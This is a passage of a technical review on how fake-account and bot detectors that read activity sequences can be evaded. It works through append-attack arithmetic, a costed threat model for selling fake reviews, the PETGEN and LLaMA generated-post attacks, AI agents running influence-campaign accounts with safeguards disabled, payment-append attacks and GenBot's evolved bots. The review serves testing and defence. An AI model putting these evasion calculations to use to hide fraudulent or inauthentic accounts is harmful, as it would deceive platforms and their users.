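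Kireev and colleagues note that a platform needs only a lower bound on the prices, because a detector that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one who pays more. Underestimating the attacker's budget is dangerous, however. In their experiments, models trained to resist an attacker with $10 still let one with $1,000 make a large profit. Prices also change. Text generators have made posts much cheaper to write since 2022, so $2 may now be too high for a lower bound.

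### Counting the events an attacker needs

Given these assumptions, simple arithmetic can show how much work an append attack takes. The example below uses invented values and does not measure any deployed model's performance.

Suppose a detector averages its event vectors (mean pooling) and computes a linear score from the result. Each event then makes its own contribution to the score, and the account's score is the average contribution. The platform flags accounts with positive scores. An account has T events with an average contribution of +s, and its operator appends k harmless-looking events that each contribute −m. The new score is

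(Ts − km) / (T + k),

which is negative when k > Ts/m. With T = 20, s = 0.5 and m = 2, Ts/m is 5, so the operator needs 6 events.

Now suppose the model reads only the latest 20 events. Each new event pushes out an old one, so it both adds harmless evidence and removes incriminating evidence. If every old event contributes exactly s, the score after k additions, for k up to 20, is

((20 − k)s − km) / 20,

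which is negative when k > 20s/(s + m). That threshold is 4 here, so 5 events suffice.

| Events added | Score, all events read | Score, latest 20 read |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.13 |
| 6 | −0.08 | −0.25 |
| 20 | −0.75 | −2.00 |

After the attacker adds 20 events, the old evidence is no longer in the windowed model's input, but it is still in the input of the model that uses the full history, although the new events outweigh it.

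The window formula applies only when every old event contributes the same amount, because the oldest events drop out first. Suppose five events contribute 2 each and the other fifteen contribute nothing, which gives the same average of 0.5. The operator needs 3 additions if those five events are the oldest, but 6 if they are the most recent, the same number as without a window.

If each abusive event continues to add s to the score, more than s/(s + m) of an account's activity must be cover for it to stay hidden. With these values, that share is one event in five. The defender can raise it by limiting m, the amount by which one harmless event can lower the score. With m capped at 0.1, the operator of the 20-event account would need to add 101 harmless events if the model reads the account's full history, and more than five-sixths of the account's later activity would have to be cover.

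### Max pooling and the sign of the weights

Under max pooling, a new event with value h_j in coordinate j changes the current maximum z_j to max(z_j, h_j), which can't be lower than z_j. Appending events therefore can't lower any coordinate of the embedding as long as the old events stay in the window.

This protects the score only if raising a coordinate never lowers the score. Suppose the first coordinate records links sent to strangers, the second records chats with old friends, and the score is twice the first coordinate minus three times the second, minus 1. An account with the pooled vector (1, 0) scores 1, so the platform flags it. If the account then chats once with an old friend, an event with the vector (0, 1), its pooled vector becomes (1, 1) and its score falls to −2. This attack takes one event, whereas the mean-pooled example took six. If neither weight were negative, the chat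 could not lower the score.

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested this idea on MalConv, a malware detector that reads a file's bytes as a sequence and applies max pooling. With full access to the model, they appended misleading bytes to 1,000 malicious files, and 95.4% of the files evaded detection. After they retrained the model with non-negative weights, only 0.6% did. Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 94.1% to 89.4%, mostly because the model missed more malware. A model that can't count anything as evidence that a file is harmless has less information to work with. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, started from the same rule and then loosened it to recover some of the lost accuracy.

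The remaining 0.6% arose because the appended bytes replaced some of the padding that MalConv uses to bring files to a fixed length. MalConv had learned in training to treat this padding as a slight sign of malware, so the attack removed evidence of malware as well as adding new evidence. Facebook also padded short sequences in its TIES experiments, so a tester should check whether padding affects the score there.

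### When new events change old ones

All these calculations assume that appending an event leaves the vectors of earlier events unchanged. This holds if the encoder computes each event's vector from that event alone, or from that event and the ones before it. It fails for many of the encoders that platforms and researchers use.

The recurrent version of TIES is bidirectional, so each event's vector also depends on later events, and its attention layer then mixes all the vectors. Suppose an old event has the value 1 in some coordinate, and a new event with the value 0 takes half of the attention weight. The old event's value falls to 0.5, and the maximum may fall too, even though the old event is still in the window. Non-negative weights in the final layer don't prevent this.

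A transformer can avoid the problem with a causal mask, which stops each event from using information from later ones. A convolutional encoder is only partly exposed. Facebook's version has a 13-event reach, so if its filters are centred, an append can change only the last six old vectors. For bidirectional and attention-based encoders without a mask, the formulas give at best a rough estimate of how many events an attack takes, and a tester has to run the attack to find the actual number.

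### A threat model for a review site

This example uses a hypothetical restaurant review site whose detector reads each account's latest 20 reviews. The prices for reviews and votes come from Kireev and colleagues' estimates for Twitter, and the other entries are invented.

| Item | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Goal | Keep 200 accounts that sell five-star reviews unflagged for 90 days |
| Appending | Up to two reviews a day per account |
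| Deleting | Hides a review from the public but not from the detector |
| Editing | Creates a new event and leaves the old version in the log |
| Retiming | Any delay before a new review, but no backdating |
| Interactions from others | Votes from the operator's own accounts or from sellers, but no control over honest users |
| Knowledge | Architecture, training method and public reviews, but no parameters or internal labels; testers repeat the attack with the parameters as a worst case |
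| Feedback | A daily check of which accounts survive, with no scores and at most 20 bans |
| Cost | $2 per review, $0.025 per vote, $30 to replace a banned account |
| Gain | $5 per paid review |
| Success | The account stays unflagged and earns more than it costs |

Attacks that get honest reviewers flagged would need a separate table, because the attacker would control different events.

The earlier formulas can be used to calculate how a detector changes an attacker's profit. Suppose a paid review adds 0.5 to an account's score and a cover review subtracts 2. The account can keep its score below zero by repeating a pattern of 15 paid reviews and 5 cover reviews. Each round earns $75 and costs $40 to write, for a profit of $35. Without a detector, all 20 reviews could be paid ones, and the profit would be $60. If the site caps the effect of a cover review at −0.1, the account needs 17 cover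 reviews for every 3 paid ones. It then earns $15 a round and still spends $40, so evasion remains possible but loses $25. That would deter an operator who makes a living selling reviews, but perhaps not a restaurant owner who runs the accounts personally and values each review at far more than $5.

New accounts are a weaker point. In the Yelp data from He and colleagues, the median reviewer has 9 reviews, after excluding anyone with fewer than 5. Without the cap, an account with 9 paid reviews needs 3 cover reviews to turn its score negative. With the cap, it needs 46 if the model uses the full history, but only 17 with the 20-review window, because the paid reviews start to drop out once the window is full.

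## Testing evasion with generated posts

Some posts lower a detector's score much more than others, although the arithmetic for the review site treated every cover review as equally useful. An attacker who can find the most misleading post may therefore need only one. He et al. tested this with PETGEN, which uses a neural network to write the one post it adds. The post has to suit the account and its subject as well as mislead the detector, because a string of misleading words would stand out to any moderator who read it.

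### How PETGEN writes a post

PETGEN takes an account's past posts, the context of each one, and a target context, which is the subject of the new post. On Yelp, a review's context is the text of genuine users' reviews of the same restaurant. On Wikipedia, each edit counts as a post, and its context is the opening paragraph of the edited page.

A recurrent network turns each past post into a vector e_t. PETGEN then measures how closely that post's context, c_t, matches the target context, b:

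a_t = cosine(v(b), v(c_t)),

where v(·) is a topic model's summary of a text as a mixture of topics. The account's history vector is a weighted average of its posts:

s = Σ_t w_t e_t, with w_t = exp(a_t) / Σ_j exp(a_j).

Suppose the target is a pizzeria, and the account has already reviewed another pizzeria (similarity 0.9), a sushi bar and a café (0.1 each). The pizzeria review gets a weight of 0.53 and the others get 0.24 each. The weighting favors relevant posts only mildly, because similarities run from 0 to 1 and so no post can outweigh another by more than a factor of e, about 2.7. If an account has 20 posts and only one is on the right subject, that post gets at most an eighth of the weight.

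The generator writes the new post one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, up to 30 tokens. It combines s with the previous token's vector to pick the next token. It first learns to reproduce each account's real last post from the earlier ones.

Words are discrete, so the generator can't learn directly from small changes in the detector's score. PETGEN therefore uses a standard technique, the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, in which the generator outputs a weighted blend of words during training instead of a single word. A small change in the weights then causes a small change in the score, which can be used to adjust the generator.

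### The four training objectives

After this first stage, He and colleagues train the generator on four objectives in turn and repeat the cycle until the results settle.

The style objective uses a second network, the discriminator D, which learns to give users' real posts higher scores than generated ones. The generator minimises

−log σ(D(p̂) − D(p)),

where p is a real post from the account, p̂ is the generated post and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the generated post's score rises relative to the real one's.

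The attack objective is

L_attack = −(1/N) Σ_u [(1 − y_u) log F(P_u, p̂_u) + y_u log(1 − F(P_u, p̂_u))].

F(P_u, p̂_u) is the detector's score for account u when the new post p̂_u follows its past posts P_u. The label y_u is 1 for a malicious account and 0 for a genuine one, and N is the number of accounts. This is the cross-entropy loss used to train detectors, with the labels swapped. For a malicious account, only the second term is nonzero. A post that leaves the score at 0.90 gives the generator a loss of 2.30, and one that lowers it to 0.40 gives a loss of 0.51. The detector's parameters stay fixed.

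For a genuine account, only the first term counts, and it rewards posts that get the account flagged. Someone testing evasion alone should drop that term, because otherwise part of the generator's training goes into getting genuine users flagged.

The topic and recent-post objectives both measure the distance between the averages of two sets of texts. For topic relevance, the loss is

‖(1/N) Σ_u φ(b_u) − (1/N) Σ_u φ(p̂_u)‖,

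where φ maps a text to a point in a feature space. For recent-post relevance, each account's last three posts take the place of its target context b_u. Both losses compare averages over many users, so they would stay the same if two users swapped their generated posts. They give the generator the right overall mix of subjects, but they can't make a particular post fit a particular account. That depends mostly on the history vector.

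### Data, detectors and rival attacks

The Yelp data covers 3,940 reviewers, 1,924 of whom Yelp's own algorithm classified as fraudulent. As with LinkedIn's model, a detector trained on these labels partly learns to imitate that algorithm. The Wikipedia data covers 794 editors, half of them vandals whom administrators had removed. For each user, He and colleagues kept the latest 20 posts. The median Wikipedia editor has 15 posts and the median Yelp reviewer only 9, so the new post makes up a tenth of that reviewer's sequence.

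The researchers attacked two detectors. The first, HRNN (hierarchical recurrent neural network), turns each post into a vector and then turns the sequence of vectors into an account embedding. The second was the part of TIES that processes the sequence. They left out the rest because neither dataset has a social graph. This version differs a great deal from Facebook's. It processes posts instead of 44 types of action, uses no graph vectors, and was trained on about 3,150 Yelp accounts or 635 Wikipedia accounts, compared with 2 million accounts at Facebook.

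The tests compare PETGEN with five other attacks. Copycat repeats one of the user's old posts on a similar subject. Three others alter Copycat's post: Hotflip swaps the word that most affects the detector's score, TextBugger deletes or swaps parts of the text, and UniTrigger adds a fixed run of words meant to mislead the detector whatever post they follow. Malcom, designed to write misleading comments on news articles, generates a new text, as PETGEN does.

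### White-box results

The white-box results for TIES were:

| Added post | Yelp F1 | Yelp attack rate | Wikipedia F1 | Wikipedia attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.686 | – | 0.617 | – |
| Copycat | 0.625 | 11.5% | 0.513 | 16.3% |
| Hotflip | 0.641 | 10.3% | 0.514 | 15.0% |
| UniTrigger | 0.679 | 9.1% | 0.515 | 15.7% |
| TextBugger | 0.637 | 11.0% | 0.520 | 16.3% |
| Malcom | 0.538 | 21.8% | 0.560 | 18.0% |
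| PETGEN | 0.501 | 35.8% | 0.478 | 24.0% |

PETGEN did the most damage on both datasets, and it hurt HRNN the most, lowering its F1 from 0.636 to 0.550 on Yelp and from 0.601 to 0.474 on Wikipedia. None of the detectors was strong even before the attack, since flagging every account would score about as well on data this balanced.

The Copycat attack repeats an old post, which takes no knowledge of the detector and no writing. It still lowered F1 a third as much as PETGEN did on Yelp and three-quarters as much on Wikipedia. The three attacks that edit the copied post did no better than the plain copy, and on Yelp they did worse. Much of the weakness therefore seems to come from how the detector handles any extra post, whatever its wording.

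He et al. don't include a control that adds each user's real next post, which would have been useful. If labels often change when an honest reviewer writes an ordinary review, the detector is unstable even without an attacker, and part of every attack's apparent success comes from that instability.

The attack rates count labels changed in either direction, so the success rate for fraudulent reviewers alone could be much higher or lower than the 35.8% on Yelp.

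### Black-box results

For the black-box test, He and colleagues designed the posts against a surrogate HRNN. With PETGEN's posts, the F1 of TIES fell to 0.554 on Yelp and 0.578 on Wikipedia. Both drops are smaller than in the white-box test, as expected. The attacker still had an unusual advantage, because the surrogate was trained on the target's predictions, which a real attacker rarely sees.

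On Wikipedia, however, the black-box attack rate was 33.0%, well above the white-box rate of 24.0%. An attacker who knows less about the detector should not do better, and measured by F1 the black-box attack did not. The attack rate ignores wrong labels that the new post corrects. The clearest example is Hotflip, which changed 13.8% of the correct labels in the black-box test on Wikipedia, yet F1 rose from 0.617 to 0.642. That is possible only if the added posts also corrected many errors. A high attack rate can therefore mean that a detector's labels change easily, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right, with little loss of overall performance.

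The Wikipedia scores also vary a lot between runs. Copycat never uses the detector or the surrogate, so its white-box and black-box results should be nearly the same. On Yelp, they are 0.625 and 0.618. On Wikipedia, TIES scored 0.513 in one test and 0.615 in the other, a gap larger than most differences between attacks on that dataset. The gap might come from retraining the detector or from the random choice of which post to copy. This variation may partly explain the large effect of copying in the white-box table, and the Yelp figures are more trustworthy.

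He and colleagues conclude that every model is harder to attack in the black-box setting, but HRNN's F1 on Yelp fell to 0.530 in the black-box test and only to 0.550 in the white-box test. The surrogate in that black-box test had the same design as the target, which probably helped the attack transfer, but the difference of 0.02 could also be noise.

### What each part of PETGEN contributes

He and colleagues tested the basic text generator alone and then with one objective at a time to separate the objectives' effects. On Yelp, the basic generator lowered F1 to 0.625, the same as copying an old post. Adding only the attack objective, aimed at TIES, lowered F1 to 0.499, with an attack rate of 45.3%. The complete system had almost the same F1, 0.501, but a lower attack rate of 35.8%.

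The other objectives therefore lowered the attack rate on Yelp by about ten points, but they made the posts fit the account better. Similarity to the user's earlier posts on related subjects rose from 0.250 to 0.398, and similarity to the target context rose from 0.476 to 0.519. A tester looking for the worst case should also run the version with only the attack objective, and treat the full system as an estimate of what an attacker could do while staying inconspicuous.

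On Wikipedia, the attack objective made almost no difference. The basic generator, which had no information about the detector, lowered F1 to 0.479. The complete system lowered it to 0.478 against TIES and 0.474 against HRNN. This fits the Copycat result in that almost any added post caused most of the drop in F1 on the smaller dataset.

PETGEN's performance also depended on how many recent posts the new one had to resemble, and He and colleagues chose three because it worked best. Against TIES on Yelp, the other settings from one to five gave F1 scores between 0.518 and 0.571. With one, two or five recent posts, PETGEN would have lowered F1 less than Malcom did, although its attack rate would still have been higher. Its published lead over Malcom therefore depends partly on a setting that an attacker could tune only by seeing the attack's results.

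A generated post also has to serve the operator's purpose. On Yelp, 70.8% of PETGEN's posts had the same sentiment as the user's real review in the same context, as measured by an automatic sentiment tool. The mismatch in the remaining posts, roughly three in ten, would be a problem for an operator who sells five-star reviews, but less so if the post is only meant to make the account look genuine.

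The evidence that people would find the posts convincing is weak. Two raters each judged which post looked more realistic in 50 pairs, each with one post by PETGEN and one by Malcom. They called 40% of the pairs equal and preferred PETGEN in 58.33% of the rest, which is 35 judgements for PETGEN and 25 for Malcom. Sixty coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time. The raters did not compare generated posts with human ones, so the test does not show whether a moderator could tell the two apart.

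### The 2025 retest

Four years later, the same three researchers attacked HRNN and TIES again on the same two datasets. The new experiment, in *ROBAD*, mainly tests a defence that trains the detector on attacked sequences, but it also includes three detectors with no defence. The third is F-BERT, which gets a vector for each post from BERT, a language model from 2018, and passes the vectors to a small transformer. This time the team tried two kinds of added post, one from PETGEN and one from Meta's general-purpose language model LLaMA. The F1 scores were:

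| Dataset | Detector | No attack | PETGEN post | LLaMA post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | HRNN | 0.675 | 0.641 | 0.628 |
| Yelp | TIES | 0.683 | 0.661 | 0.659 |
| Yelp | F-BERT | 0.601 | 0.587 | 0.571 |
| Wikipedia | HRNN | 0.658 | 0.605 | 0.628 |
| Wikipedia | TIES | 0.666 | 0.591 | 0.581 |
| Wikipedia | F-BERT | 0.582 | 0.573 | 0.570 |

LLaMA's posts did more damage than PETGEN's in five of the six comparisons, though often by very little. PETGEN needs a specially trained generator and, at full strength, access to the detector or a surrogate, whereas a general-purpose language model comes ready to use. If such a model does as much harm, the attack has become much easier, and a platform can't rely on attackers lacking machine-learning skills. The description of the LLaMA attack omits the model version and the instructions used, so other researchers can't repeat it exactly.

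F-BERT's F1 fell the least under the PETGEN attack on both datasets, but it was also the lowest before the attack. When a detector already separates the two classes poorly, its F1 has less room to fall, so the small drop alone doesn't show that F-BERT is more resistant to the attack.

### Why the Yelp drop shrank

In 2021, PETGEN reduced the F1 score of TIES on Yelp by 0.185, or 27% of its original value. In 2025, it reduced the score by 0.022, or 3%. On Wikipedia, the reduction fell from 0.139 to 0.075. The researchers don't comment on these differences.

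Some causes can be ruled out because both experiments used the same numbers of users and posts, kept the latest 20 posts, limited posts to 30 tokens and averaged over five splits of the data. Two training settings differed, however. The 2021 experiment used a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 64, while *ROBAD* used 0.001 and batches of 32. The trained models were also clearly different, because without an attack HRNN scored about 0.04 higher on Yelp and 0.06 higher on Wikipedia in the later experiment, and TIES scored 0.05 higher on Wikipedia. It is also unclear whether the 2025 attack was white-box and which detector PETGEN trained against.

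The 2025 attack may have been a black-box one, though this is conjecture. That would account for some of the difference, but probably not most of it, because the 2021 black-box attack still cut F1 on Yelp by 0.132.

The new PETGEN may also have been badly trained, or trained against the wrong detector. Even then, its posts should still lower F1 about as much as a copied post did in 2021, to between 0.618 and 0.625. In 2025, F1 was well above that range, at 0.661, and LLaMA's posts gave almost the same result.

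A change in the detector therefore looks like the better explanation. Two detectors can have the same F1 without an attack and still differ in how close their scores are to the threshold. If the 2021 version of TIES gave many accounts scores near 0.5, any new post that shifted those scores slightly would have changed their labels. A very low learning rate could produce such a model, because training might stop before the scores had moved far apart. Before the attack, TIES scored almost the same on Yelp in both years, which fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it. Random variation is a less likely cause, because the Copycat result on Yelp changed so little between the two 2021 tests.

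A tester could find out why the results differ fairly easily by training TIES several times with each group of settings, then adding a copied post, the user's real next post, a language model's post and a PETGEN post to the same accounts. If the copied and real posts change many labels under the 2021 settings and few under the 2025 ones, the detector's training is responsible. If only PETGEN's effect changes, the attack is responsible. The tester should also publish how far each account's score was from the threshold and count the malicious accounts separately. Until someone runs this test, 0.501 and 0.661 are both possible outcomes for nominally the same detector and attack, and neither is a safe estimate for another platform.

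### Accounts that language models run

PETGEN adds one generated post to a human-written post history. By 2026, some operators were using AI to run whole accounts. ChinaTechNews' *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes influence campaigns in which hundreds of AI agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts. The operators used open Chinese models, which they could run on their own machines, and had turned off the safeguards in most cases.

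US officials and security researchers called the campaigns crude, but the Iranian campaign's accounts, which posed as ordinary Americans, gained nearly 80,000 followers while active in the first half of the year. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that Meta removed 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts from an Iran-based operation that matches this description. One of the Israeli campaigns created thousands of accounts. These cases show that AI-run accounts can last long enough to find an audience, but not how many accounts the platforms' automated detectors caught.

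In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had language models imitate 6,326 real users of Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages. For each user, a model wrote a short persona from up to ten old conversations. A search found the user's five most similar past threads, and a second model wrote a reply at the point where the user had actually replied. The persona and retrieved threads serve the same purpose as PETGEN's history vector but use ordinary tools. Unlike PETGEN, the writing model was not rewarded for fooling a detector.

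The team then trained classifiers to tell the real posts from the imitations and averaged the scores of each user's posts to judge the account. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve. They also tested the classifiers on Fox8-23, a set of Twitter accounts that posted AI-written text and gave themselves away in their own messages. The best results were:

| Test data | Single post | Whole account |
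|---|---|---|
| Imitations of Reddit and Telegram users | 0.969 | 0.993 |
| Fox8-23 | 0.722 | 0.989 |

Averaging works because a weak signal adds up over many posts. On Fox8-23, 20 posts per account were enough for a score of about 0.97. For an attack like PETGEN's, however, the single-post column is the relevant one, because one generated post among nineteen human ones hardly changes the average. A defender would have to recognise that post on its own, and the classifier did this poorly outside its training data. An operator of an AI-run account could also dilute the average by mixing in copied human posts, as with mean pooling. Trokhymovych and colleagues did not test such mixtures.

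Posts written by larger language models are harder to detect. The best classifier scored 0.978 on single posts from a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.961 on those from a model with 235 billion. It scored 0.986 when the writing model was given only the persona, and 0.953 when the model was also given the user's similar past threads. It scored 0.99 on posts over 150 characters and 0.92 on those under 50. None of these drops is large, but the classifier had trained on text from the same two models. A similar classifier, trained on a different collection of AI-written social media posts, scored 0.974 on that collection but 0.582 on single posts in Fox8-23. Trokhymovych and colleagues expect their results to overstate performance against current bots, because the bots in Fox8-23 are old and had already revealed that they were bots. They also advise against using the scores to ban accounts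 automatically.

There is less evidence on detectors that use the activity sequence. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, tested 11 existing detectors on Fox8-23 and on BotSim-24, a dataset whose bots are language-model agents in a simulated social network. An LSTM-based sequence detector had an F1 of 0.963 on Fox8-23 and 0.812 on BotSim-24. A method that writes each account's actions as a string of symbols fell from 0.808 to 0.489. When Wang and colleagues limited their own detector to the order of original posts, reposts and replies, it scored 0.874 on Fox8-23 and 0.447 on BotSim-24. The order of the simulated bots' actions apparently did little to identify them, although these sequences contain no timing, which might have revealed more.

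The high scores on Fox8-23 are less reassuring than they look. Using only profile information, such as the creation date and follower count, the new detector matched its full version on Fox8-23 at 0.985 and beat it on BotSim-24, with 0.990 against 0.976. Profiles are among the easiest things for an operator to manipulate, so this suggests that the datasets contain shortcuts. Fox8-23 takes its genuine users from older collections, such as Gilani-17 and Botometer-Feedback-2019, and a classifier may be learning which accounts are older. Wang and colleagues also split each dataset at random, so the detectors trained on bots from the same source as those in the test. The results are therefore little evidence of how the detectors would perform against a new campaign that uses a different model.

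Rewriting posts can weaken text-based detection even without a language model. In *Account-history features for social bot detection*, Katyal (2026) used simple rules to remove surplus links, hashtags and capitals from bots' tweets. This lowered a text classifier's area under the ROC curve from 0.842 to 0.785 but did not affect a classifier based on account history.

A campaign also leaves evidence across accounts. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, planted GPT-written messages in real streams of posts. Combining a single-message detector's scores by user, time and topic revealed clear patterns from the planted campaigns. One PETGEN post on one account would leave no such pattern, but an operator who needs hundreds of accounts to discuss the same subject in the same week would find it harder to avoid leaving one.

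## Testing evasion with added actions, payments and connections

PETGEN attacks a detector through the wording of a post, but TIES and LinkedIn's model take actions and requests as input, not text. To mislead such a detector, an operator has to choose which actions to add or which accounts to connect to. Fursov and colleagues tested this kind of attack on trained sequence encoders, using bank customers' payments. Experiments on social accounts have mostly attacked detectors that use the graph of connections, or simpler detectors that compare strings of actions or count actions.

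### Choosing payments to add

Each payment in the bank data has an amount, a time and a merchant category, such as pharmacy or cash machine. In two of the four datasets, Age 1 and Age 2, the model predicts which of four age groups a customer belongs to. In the third, it predicts whether a customer will leave the bank, and in the fourth, whether a borrower will default. None of these tasks involves fraud, and few customers would change their spending to appear older. The results are still relevant to fake-account detection because the attacked models are recurrent and convolutional encoders, as in TIES, and several of the attacks only append events.

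The attacker works on a surrogate model, which Fursov and colleagues trained on data from other customers of the same bank. The surrogate was nearly as accurate as the target. On the Age 1 dataset, for example, the surrogate scored 0.548 and the target 0.562 when both were GRUs, which are similar to LSTMs but simpler.

One way to choose a payment is to follow the surrogate's gradient. The attacker appends a random payment, takes the vector e of its merchant category and computes

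e′ = e + ε · sign(∇ₑL),

where L is the surrogate's loss on the correct label, ∇ₑL is the direction in which changing e raises that loss fastest, and ε is the step size. The new point e′ rarely matches a real category, so the attack substitutes the category whose vector lies closest.

Suppose a bookshop has the vector (0.2, 0.9), a pharmacy (1.1, 0.1) and a cash machine (0.9, 1.8). The attacker starts with a bookshop purchase, and the gradient is (0.3, −0.8). With ε = 1, the new point is (1.2, −0.1). The pharmacy's vector is closest to this point, so the attacker replaces the bookshop purchase with a pharmacy purchase. The published version repeats this for 30 steps and appends four payments, or six in the credit-default data.

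The other method uses a language model trained on payments instead of words. The model learns to fill in payments that have been hidden from a sequence, so it can suggest purchases that would fit the customer's history. The attacker tries a batch of suggestions on the surrogate and keeps the most damaging one. A stepwise version adds one payment at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces the surrogate's confidence in the correct label.

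### What the success rates measure

The most striking result comes from Age 2. The target model's accuracy was 0.663 before the attack, and after the stepwise attack had added two payments, its "adversarial accuracy" was 0.12. The two numbers are not comparable. Fursov and colleagues describe adversarial accuracy as the share of customers the model still classifies correctly, but their formula is

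(1/N) Σᵢ 1[C(xᵢ) = C(x̃ᵢ)],

where C(xᵢ) is the predicted label before the attack, C(x̃ᵢ) is the label after it, and 1[·] equals 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. This is the share of unchanged predictions, right or wrong. Without an attack it would be 1.

The true accuracy after the attack could be anywhere from 0 to 0.46. Before the attack, 337 of the 1,000 customers had wrong labels. The upper limit assumes that the 120 predictions that stayed the same were all correct and that the attack happened to correct all 337 wrong ones, for a total of 457. An attack that pushes labels away from the truth would correct far fewer, but the published figures don't show how many.

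The 0.12 may also be a misprint. Another column in the same table divides the share of changed predictions by the number of changed events, and it gives 0.39 for this attack. At that rate, two added payments would have changed 78% of predictions and left 22% unchanged. For every other append attack in the table, the two figures agree to within rounding.

Fursov and colleagues conclude that changing an average of two payments fools a model with a probability of at least 0.8. Of the black-box attacks on GRUs that changed no more than two payments, only this one reached that level, and it falls just short if the correct figure is 0.22. Appending two payments changed 51% to 55% of predictions on Age 1 and 38% to 45% on customer departures. These rates are still high, given that the payment histories average 86 and 48 payments respectively.

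Limiting an attacker to appending payments did little to weaken the attacks in the black-box tests. On Age 2, replacing about 3.5 existing payments with the gradient method changed 79% of predictions, and appending four changed 81%. On credit default, appending six payments changed 56%, while replacing more than eight changed 33%. Replacement was more effective in several white-box tests.

The rates count label changes in both directions, as PETGEN's do. Credit default is the only task where a customer has an obvious reason to cheat, and a risky borrower gains only if the prediction changes from "will default" to "will repay". The results also lack a comparison with randomly chosen payments. The models for the other three tasks were right only 55% to 68% of the time, so many customers probably had scores close to a boundary, where any purchase might change the label. Fursov and colleagues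 note that the attacks work best on borderline cases.

Longer histories were harder to attack. In the customer-departure data, attacks changed the predicted label of short sequences more often, and needed more added payments to change the label of long ones. The formula for mean pooling predicts the same pattern, although these encoders are more complicated than mean pooling.

### When the surrogate has a different design

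An operator who doesn't know the target's architecture may train a surrogate with a different architecture. Fursov and colleagues tested this case by using a convolutional network (CNN) to attack an LSTM. The table gives the share of predictions that changed, calculated from their figures.

| Dataset and attack | Payments added | White-box, GRU | GRU surrogate, GRU target | CNN surrogate, LSTM target |
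|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 1, language model | 2 | 77% | 51% | 60% |
| Age 1, gradient | 4 | 100% | 53% | 70% |
| Age 2, language model | 2 | 85% | 75% | 18% |
| Age 2, gradient | 4 | 95% | 81% | 20% |
| Departure, language model | 2 | 47% | 38% | 50% |
| Departure, gradient | 4 | 65% | 54% | 57% |
| Credit default, language model | 6 | 20% | 27% | 35% |
| Credit default, gradient | 6 | 86% | 56% | 36% |

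On Age 2, changing the models cut the success of both attacks by about three-quarters. The gradient attack on credit default also became weaker. On Age 1 and customer departures, the attacks became slightly stronger, although Fursov and colleagues conclude that attacks become much weaker when the surrogate and target are different types of model. The last two columns differ in both target and surrogate, so these changes may only reflect that the LSTM was easier to fool on some datasets and harder on others.

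Another test reversed the roles and used a GRU to attack a CNN. On Age 1, the language-model attack changed 91% of predictions and the gradient attack 98%, well above the GRU's success against another GRU. Keeping the architecture secret may therefore help on some datasets but not others. A tester should try several surrogates and report the strongest attack.

### Spending and realism

The attack doesn't require large purchases, which would be too expensive for most people. Fursov and colleagues appended one payment to each Age 1 history and varied the spending limit. The payment changed 91% of predictions with a limit of 300, 80% with a limit of 1,000, and 96% with a limit of 100,000. They attribute this to the model taking most of its information from the merchant category and little from the amount.

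The paper doesn't state whether this was a white-box test, but it probably was, since four payments chosen using a surrogate model changed only 53% of Age 1 predictions. The finding about money is still useful, because a fake-account detector that relied mainly on the type of action would have the same weakness. An operator could steer it with the cheapest example of each type.

The gradient attack also used only about 15 of the 187 merchant categories in Age 1. Just 11% of its added payments were in categories already in the customer's history, compared with 58% for the language-model attack. The gradient attack's purchases therefore look less natural, but a classifier that Fursov and colleagues trained to spot attacked histories recognised appended payments from both attacks almost every time.

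### Evolving bots that blend into a crowd

Bot operators often use the same software for a whole group of accounts, so the accounts repeat the same runs of actions. *Social Fingerprinting* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector that looks for this repetition. It encodes each Twitter account's history as a string, called digital DNA, with separate letters for tweets, replies and retweets. For each number k, it then finds the longest run of letters that at least k accounts share.

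Three accounts might have the short histories PPRS, SPPR and PRSP, where P is a post, R a reply and S a share. The longest run of actions shared by at least two of them has three letters, and the longest shared by all three, PR, has two. Plotting this length against k, the minimum number of accounts that must share the run, gives a curve. The curve stays high even for large k when the accounts are bots under common control, but drops quickly when they belong to unrelated people.

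In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues (2019) attacked this detector with GenBot, a genetic algorithm. GenBot repeatedly makes random changes to candidate groups of invented accounts and keeps the changes that bring a group's curve closer to that of real people.

The real group consisted of 3,474 Twitter users who had answered researchers' questions and so shown that they were human. GenBot used the latest 2,000 actions of each. It started from 30 identical groups, in which every account performed 1,000 actions of one type, then 500 of each of the others. In every generation, it changed an average of 0.4 letters per account, moved accounts between groups and swapped sections of history between accounts. A change survived only if it reduced the distance

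D(P, Q) = ½ [Σ P ln(P/Q) + Σ Q ln(Q/P)],

where P and Q are the curves of the real and invented groups, treated as probability distributions. After 20,000 generations, the area under the bots' curve was within 3% of the real one. Earlier methods, which shuffled or resampled pieces of real users' histories, had reached about half the real area at best.

Cresci and colleagues then ran the detector on a mix of evolved bots and real users. Recall was 0.210, compared with 0.858 for ordinary bots, and F1 was 0.298, compared with 0.923. Accuracy was 0.505, about the same as random guessing.

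A second detector did slightly better on the evolved bots than on ordinary ones, with an F1 of 0.480 against 0.435. Cresci and colleagues describe it as content-based, but they don't explain what content it received from bots that exist only as strings of actions. This makes the comparison hard to interpret, so the evidence for evasion comes mainly from the detector GenBot was designed to evade.

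The evolved bots had a weakness of their own. Real people tend to favour one kind of action, whereas GenBot's random changes spread the actions almost evenly. Normalised entropy measures this spread:

H = −Σ p log p / log 3,

where p is the share of each action type. It averaged about 0.8 for real users and nearly 1, the maximum, for the bots. An account with 65% posts, 22% replies and 13% shares scores 0.80. A detector could add this measure, but an operator could also add it to GenBot's distance and evolve the bots again. Cresci and colleagues didn't test that next round.

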